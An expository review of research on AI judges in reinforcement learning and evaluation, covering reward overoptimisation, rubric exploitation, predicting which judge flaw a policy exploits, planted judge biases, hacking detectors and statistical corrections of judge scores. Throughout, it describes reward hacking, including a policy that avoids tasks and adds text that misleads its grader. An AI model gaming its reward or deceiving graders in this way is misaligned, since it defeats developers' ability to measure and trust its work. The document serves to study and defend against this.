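Training each new model on the previous one's text rarely strengthens a trait by itself. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized open models traits such as flattery, superstition or contempt for people. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on text written by the previous round's model. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. Only 12 of the 270 runs on generated documents amplified the trait by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it turned into strings of lucky emojis.

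Preference training with DPO gave different results. The researchers always marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. When each round continued from the latest weights, superstition and a mystical, effusive tone often grew from round to round. These traits rarely grew when each round started again from the original model, and any growth stopped early.

These labels favoured the trait in every round, as a biased judge would. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference grows similarly in self-rewarding loops. It also cites an experiment in which political bias increased over successive rounds even after the researchers controlled model collapse. Roe and colleagues note that this experiment used GPT-2 and suggest limiting how long developers keep training the same weights on new preferences.

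## Training experiments in which a model is optimised against a judge

A judge that slightly favours long answers may distort a ranking by a few points. When a model is trained against that judge with reinforcement learning, the same slight preference can lead it to produce mostly long answers, because each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, regardless of why they scored well.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

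Suppose a policy writes a long answer half the time and an equally good short one the other half, and the judge scores the long one 0.5 points higher. As in the earlier example with bulleted lists, a half-point bonus multiplies the odds by about 148 when β is 0.1, so the share of long answers rises from 50% to 99.3%. Even if the long answer is 0.3 points worse and the judge deducts that from its score, it still scores 0.2 points higher than the short one, and its share rises to 88%.

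Answers that exploit a flaw in the judge can also be too rare to matter at first but become common later. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are poor, 9.9% are good, and 0.1% are useless but fool the judge. Their true quality is 0, 1 and 0 respectively, but the judge scores them 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the penalty weakens.

| β | Good answers | Deceptive answers | Average score | Average true quality |
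|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

Good answers gain most at first because they are 99 times as common as deceptive ones. As the penalty weakens, the deceptive answers' higher score outweighs their rarity. True quality then collapses while the score keeps rising.

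Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in trained models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and treated its score as true quality, which they could then measure throughout training. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then fell. Later work found the same rise and fall in models trained directly on preferences, without a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern holds across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

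### The same policy under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this pattern in rubric-based training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, and changed only the judge between runs. Their reference was a panel of three models that played no part in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92% of each.

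Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted as in the rubric, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
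|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The exploitation rate in medicine rose similarly for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The exploitation rate may have risen partly because real improvement slowed. The policy writes new answers at each check, so some criteria will gain credit by chance. When there are fewer real improvements, mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if the judge errs no more often than before. The widening gap between the two scores is better evidence of reward hacking than the exploitation rate alone.

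The two policies' scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, also diverged. The policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. That drop is about a fifth of the gain, although the paper gives it as a quarter. The policy trained against the strong judge finished at 0.316. By this measure, both policies finished better than they started, and the weak judge's errors removed only part of the improvement.

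The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe what went wrong in all 53,447 exploited cases, and a smaller model to sort the descriptions. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts.
- In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had only implied, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
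- In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Training also barely changed those proportions. Both judges apparently read criteria too generously in the same ways, although the proportions may look more alike than they are because the same models classified every case.

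### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers to 500 medical questions from the untrained model and the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

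| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of unwanted content. During training, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims. The experiment did not include training on a rebalanced rubric, so it does not show that the imbalance caused the decline.

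The prompt for judging without a rubric also favoured the untrained model's shorter answers, because it included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap. The result also depends on the questions, since on HealthBench the overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

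Developers can look for missing criteria before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric, and another confirms the defect. A third model then revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Policies trained on the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The method can only fix defects that its models recognise.

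### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answer, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which kind a policy will learn to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict this before training:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that have a particular flaw. The false-positive rate is the share of those flawed answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of flawed answers rewarded in each step at the start of training.

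The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The judges compared the model's answers with reference answers, and a separate program recorded which of the model's answers were actually correct. The researchers also tracked 14 known types of answer that contain no solution but are accepted by some judges.

Each training step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems. In one run, flaw A appeared in 2.13% of the starting policy's answers, or 5.5 per step. The judge accepted 61% of those, so the exposure was 3.3 rewarded answers per step. Flaw B appeared in 0.59% of answers, or 1.5 per step, and the judge accepted 90% of those, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited A first, from about step 60, although a test of the judge alone would have identified B as the greater danger.

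The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers with that flaw rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest propensity in two. In six further runs, the researchers planted two flaws, one with higher exposure and the other with a higher value on one of exposure's two factors, false-positive rate or propensity. The flaw with higher exposure was again exploited first in all six.

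A judge's accuracy on the policy's normal answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept two types of flawed answer much more often.

Exposure predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits, because the policy changes during training. In three of the six further runs, the other planted flaw later replaced the first. Once most answers in a group share a flaw, answers with that flaw no longer score much above the group's average, but an answer with a flaw that the judge accepts more often still does. Blocking one flaw can also lead the policy to exploit another. When the researchers rejected one flaw by rule in each of four repeated runs, the policy always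 exploited either another flaw or the one that had originally led, and exposure predicted which flaw in three of the runs. Lamparth and colleagues study a similar substitution using length penalties.

### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, led to exploitation. GRPO's comparison within each group offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of

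√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

An accepted answer's group-normalised advantage is 1.62 when the judge accepts two of the eight answers in a group, but only 0.72 when it accepts five. On a hard problem, a flawed answer that the judge accepts may be one of the few rewarded answers in its group, so the update strengthens it much more than if the judge had accepted most of the group.

Flaws are also less likely to spread on easy problems, because a flaw becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts answers containing it more often than the group's other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy problems, so a flaw accepted 61% of the time would spread little or not at all. The same flaw would spread a lot on hard problems, where these judges accepted only 19% to 23% of answers. However, the two sets of problems came from different mixes of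 sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

These experiments show how a known flaw spreads, but not how often policies discover flaws on their own. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers had any of the 14 flaws. Even if a judge accepted them all, exposure would be below 0.03, far below 1.92, the lowest value that led to exploitation in the main runs. The researchers therefore planted the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on examples that contained them. These made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the later runs. Larger models trained for longer may find flaws that are not on the list, and exposure can't be calculated for a flaw nobody has identified.

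### Judges with deliberate biases

Researchers can also plant the bias in the judge, which makes it easier to see when hacking starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used

training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if an answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. A Qwen3.5-27B judge gives the clean score, and a second copy of it checks for the feature. The four features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with one bias per run.

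They dated the start of hacking to when the gap between the training and clean scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both crossed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the policy never exploited the feature (phrases of blessing on instruction-following and the rigid format on HealthBench), perhaps because it rarely produced it.

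Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature tended to appear in successful answers early in training. The researchers suggest that training on the real task also reinforces the feature in that case. But six runs are too few to distinguish this explanation from Lyu and colleagues' simpler one, that frequent features get more chances to earn a reward.

The size of the planted bonus mattered less. With the rigid format on instruction-following, the share of answers with the feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This fits the earlier GRPO example, where the size of the bonus hardly mattered.

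Hacking also reduced performance on the task. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without the planted bias scored 47.4, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers in pairs, several of the hacked policies lost little or no performance, possibly because that judge shares some of the planted biases.

### Detecting hacking without a clean score

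Outside such experiments, no clean score exists. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that reads training logs, compares early and late answers, and estimates when a shortcut took hold. The better of its two versions found the starting point in all six test runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed three. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

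Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

for the same answers, per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. As it learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap should approach zero. In all four main runs, the point where the gap was closest to zero lay within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weak judges, the training score never gave such a warning.

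However, the check can't detect a flaw in the rubric, because it only compares the policy's normal behaviour with its behaviour when it follows the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap between the two kept narrowing until training ended, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Training on part of the rubric at a time

A policy may learn one template that satisfies a common criterion, such as "well organised", on every question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by randomly removing a fraction f of the criteria in each question's rubric at each step, keeping at least three, and calculating the reward from the rest. They scored all answers in a group, which respond to the same question, on the same criteria so that the scores remained comparable.

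On average, this doesn't change which answers score higher, at least before GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. It does add noise, especially when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its lead whichever criteria remain. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of shortcuts, but they present the idea as intuition, not an established cause.

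GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 policies during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the reference judge on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table shows average scores from the reference judge between steps 400 and 600.

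| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The gains in science are more convincing than those in medicine. Most figures come from a single training run, and the researchers repeated only one set-up, the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine with 50% dropout. The first run scored 26.2%, a gain of three points and the largest reported in medicine, but the second scored 23.1%, almost the same as without dropout.

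Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout. With 50% dropout it fell 16.4 points, to about 53%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better policy than either run ended with, but finding the peak requires a reference judge, and the one used here cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Removing 60% of the criteria scored slightly worse than removing none, probably because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

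Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons they highlight. The 2.8-point gain comes from the set-up they ran twice, but in the earlier pair of runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

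### How far a reference judge can certify the result

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference judge could not make its score fall while the training score rises. That is true if the bias adds the same amount to every answer, but a fixed bias against long answers would also lower the score as answers grow longer. Their science runs gave independent evidence that the answers got worse. Every late answer from the ordinary policy reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

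Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. On medical criteria, the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5, barely above the 80.2 of GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the strong judge's new credits, but either the panel or the judge could have been right in those cases, so the rate may not measure exploitation alone. The experts had also graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so the check did not cover answers that training had pushed towards a judge's weaknesses.

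Answers of that kind can fool the reference judge too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned in writing first. On ordinary answers, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference about as well as a reasoning judge with 4 billion (0.88 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

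When policies were trained against the direct judges, their reference scores rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. When policies were trained against the reasoning judges, their reference scores kept rising, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The reasoning judges had not solved the problem, although the reference scores made it look as if they had. The researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the grader. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, without success. The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, which uses a different judge and different questions. GPT-4.1 preferred its creative writing answers to Gemini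 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

A falling reference score is a useful warning, but a rising one doesn't prove that the answers are better. The reasoning judges were trained on written reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, the reference judge, and may have picked up its blind spots. Policies optimised against judges without this training fooled those judges but not the reference. An unrelated reference judge should help, though GPT-4.1's verdicts show that it may not be enough.

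Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of questions, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. A panel of three judges with equally correlated errors would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Optimisation could make shared errors more common by steering a policy towards answers on which the judges make the same mistake.

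Researchers can check for reward hacking more reliably when they know the correct answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weak judge supplied the rewards for a stronger policy, while a program checked whether the policy's final answers were correct. The researchers defined reward hacking as a decline during training in the judge's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This measure needs no reference judge, but it requires checkable answers, which most tasks given to AI judges lack.

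## What can be proved about correcting judges and removing bias

When no program can check the answers, people can grade a small sample, and developers can use those grades to correct the AI judge's scores on the rest. Statistical theory shows when this gives the right result and how many human labels it can save. Researchers have also proved that, for rewards used in training, some popular tests can't show whether a remedy has removed a bias.

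### Recovering the true pass rate

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. Let θ be the share of a system's answers that are good, t the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f its false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate p is then

p = t × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it to AI judges and estimating t and f from human-labelled answers.

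Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and 30% of system A's answers are good. The judge then passes 0.9 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 41% of A's answers. The formula gives (41% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) = 30%, the true share of good answers.

The denominator t − f, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often, which leaves the formula undefined because it divides by zero. Dividing by J also magnifies errors in p. A one-point error becomes about 1.4 points if J is 0.7 and ten points if J is 0.1.

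Small errors in f matter most when the judge passes few items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. If it called 5% of a large set of pairs similar, the formula would give a true share of 2.2%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 5%. The study's confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty, but they assume the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

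If a judge monitoring a deployed agent reports no failures, there may be none, or the judge may be unable to recognise them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that such a report gives no upper bound on the true failure rate unless people have also checked some of the conversations.

### One correction for two systems

Now suppose 25% of system B's answers are good. The judge again passes 90% of the good answers, but it passes 35% of the bad ones, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more plausible.

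| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 30% | 25% |
| Judge's score | 41% | 49% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 30% | 41% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 30% | 25% |

System B is five points worse than System A but appears eight points better. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens B's false lead to 11 points, because the formula divides the whole difference by 0.7, including the part caused by the judge's leniency towards B. Developers therefore need to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system. These rates do differ in practice. GPT-5, for example, passed a much larger share of its own failed programs than of those written by unrelated models.

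*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in a real comparison. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
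| Judge's uncorrected scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Same correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a true lead of about five points into an estimated deficit of 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate corrections avoided this false conclusion, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

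Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for every system and treat a clear difference between systems as a warning. Finding no clear difference does not guarantee that a shared correction will work. In mathematics, the difference in J was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a wrong result with high confidence.

Two systems can also have the same J when the judge's error rates on them differ. Suppose the judge passes 95% of another system's good answers and 25% of its bad ones, so J is 0.70, as it was for A. If 30% of this system's answers are good, its score is 46%, and applying A's correction gives 37% instead of the true 30%. Comparing t and f separately would reveal the problem.

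### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels, without estimating t and f. People grade a random sample of a system's answers, and the judge grades the same sample and many other answers by the same system. The estimate of the true pass rate is

H + λ × (P − P_H)

H is the share of the sample that people accept, P_H is the judge's pass rate on the sample, and P is its pass rate on the other answers. The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. The original 2023 method sets λ to 1, and a later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

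Suppose people grade 200 of system B's answers and accept 26%. The judge passes 52% of the same answers but 49% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than B's usual answers. With a weight of λ = 1, the estimate falls by the full three points to 23%. The best weight here is about 0.4, which gives 24.8%, close to the true 25%.

The subtraction cancels the judge's bias on average, as in Xia and colleagues' correction of AI preference labels. But a poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. In this example, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points with the human labels alone, 3.4 with λ = 1, and 2.7 with the best weight.

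The method requires the human labels to be correct and the labelled answers to be a random sample of the same system's work. Answers that users complained about would not be a random sample. Reusing labels from another system doesn't remove the need to label this system's answers. Fiedler shows that, with reused labels, λ must equal 1/J to remove the bias, which gives the same shared correction that failed above.

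With separate labels for each model, PPI++ was the most reliable method in his tests. In mathematics, its estimates of Gemma's lead were within about one point of the truth. In biology, it got the direction right but put the lead at 13 to 15 points when it was actually five. A likely reason is that a judge with a J near zero adds almost no information about Gemma's answers, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which questions happened to be in the labelled sample.

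### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any method of this kind could save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited judge labels, n human labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

For system A in the example, ρ² is 0.43, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 350 human labels alone. For system B, ρ² is 0.23, and the equivalent is about 260 human labels. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the two sets of verdicts from random samples. Collecting more judge labels can't raise it.

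The paper's main theorem covers a judge whose verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see why, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% correct. The judge is most useful if it catches every wrong answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and only half of those are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. This value approaches two only as the model and the judge both approach 100% accuracy.

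In practice, the savings were usually smaller. On general exam questions and MT-Bench, the limit calculated from real verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the limit was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

The theorem mainly assumes that grading is about as hard as answering. If a task is much easier to check than to do, or the judge has a reference solution, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is four instead of two. Strong judges of 2026 could therefore save many labels when grading older or smaller models. The limit matters most for the newest models, when no better judge exists.

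Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate guarantees little without correction. If a judge's verdicts are 85% correct for every model, its score for a model can still be up to 15 points too high or too low. The judge is then certain to rank two models correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points.

A judge weaker than the models it evaluates can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers serve as the answer key. Two models both get those 80 right, but one gets five of the other 20 right and the better one gets 15. On those 20 questions, the key marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so the better model scores 85 and the other scores 95.

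### Extensions from 2026

Recent work mostly tries to get better estimates from the same labels or to relax the sampling assumptions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ and a related estimator more precise than the older error-rate formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds constraints on the judge's error rates when estimating how often a system fails. These constraints can help when labels are scarce, but only if they hold for the system under test.

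*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses judge labels more selectively. On about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree, so they could rely on the judge mainly for those comparisons.

Standard PPI also assumes that earlier results don't affect which answers people grade next. Ranking websites may break this assumption if they collect more votes on pairs of models that are hard to rank. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to this case.

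*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested judges on finding the best few items in a list. A weaker, cheaper judge with a bias correction usually cost less than a leading model to find the same share of those items. But only the leading model found all of them, and it did so for about 42 cents, so the weaker judge saved little money.

### Why preferences don't settle the reward

Correcting an evaluation score doesn't change the system being tested, but correcting a reward changes what the policy learns. A remedy that works on existing answers may therefore fail on the answers the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues call one such failure reward bias substitution, in which the policy exploits another bias after a remedy removes the first.

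Many different rewards fit the same preferences. Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair is both more accurate and more confident. A reward for accuracy and a reward for confidence then fit the labels equally well, so the data can't show which one the reward model has learned.

The paper also cites a formal result that preferences determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. This ambiguity can't cause the confusion between features, because the constant affects neither preferences nor training. The confusion comes from training pairs with too little variety or from annotators who share the bias.

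Rankings also don't determine the scale of the reward. If a remedy halves every difference in score, all the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if the KL penalty β had doubled. A test that only checks which answer scores higher can't detect this.

### Why a fixed test can't certify a remedy

Developers usually test a remedy on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. If they also use those answers to estimate how much reward for length to subtract, the corrected reward will show no linear dependence on length when tested on them, whatever happens later in training.

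The result of training depends on which features go together in the policy's own answers, and the audit set may not reflect this.

The proof uses a simple model with three features: length, confidence and quality. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training. Only quality has real value, but the original reward is the sum of all three. The remedy removes length from the sum. The features are unrelated in the audit set. The proof considers four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features.

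When β is 1, rewarding length also raises the average of any other feature by its correlation with length. Removing length from the reward eliminates that increase. The table compares training with the corrected reward to training with the original.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
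| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The audit answers and both rewards are the same in all four cases, so every score calculated from them is the same too. Even knowing the true quality of every audit answer wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the starting policy.

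The labels in the table cover more than their names suggest. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature as redirection, even a decrease. In their example of substitution, confidence falls, so the policy has not replaced one bias with another in the ordinary sense. In the "contaminated" success, confidence falls and quality rises, which most developers would welcome. The proof still holds for real substitution, because changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 without changing any audit score.

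A more important limit is that the theorem assumes the audit answers come from a source other than the starting policy. If a developer samples them from that policy and knows β, they can estimate what training will produce by weighting each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. The paper acknowledges this exception, but notes that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting policy rarely writes. The theorem therefore applies to benchmarks with fixed answers, such as RewardBench 2, but not to every test a developer could run before training.

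### The extra measurement

The developer can distinguish the outcomes by comparing two policies, one optimised with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, and measuring how average quality and every other spurious feature differ between them. The answers to compare can come from a short training run or from using the reward model to pick the best of several samples. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting policy.

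The proof that these measurements are sufficient follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by the same quantities. Obtaining the measurements is harder, because the developer needs a complete list of spurious features, and a policy could exploit any that the list omits. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too hesitant on others.

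Measuring quality often requires a judge too. The judge may grade the two policies' answers with different error rates, so people need to label a sample of each policy's answers.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To test whether substitution happens in real training, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each version four times.

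| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the chance that a right answer comes with more stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have concluded that the remedy worked.

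It is less certain that the policy exploited confidence instead of length. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four, and shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model find the right answer. That would be closer to what the paper calls overcorrection. Penalising length and unjustified confidence together would help to separate the two explanations, since accuracy should recover if confidence was the cause. The experiment used only one small policy, one reward model and penalties of a fixed size, so it doesn't show that every length penalty reduces accuracy.

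The researchers also analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the question. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

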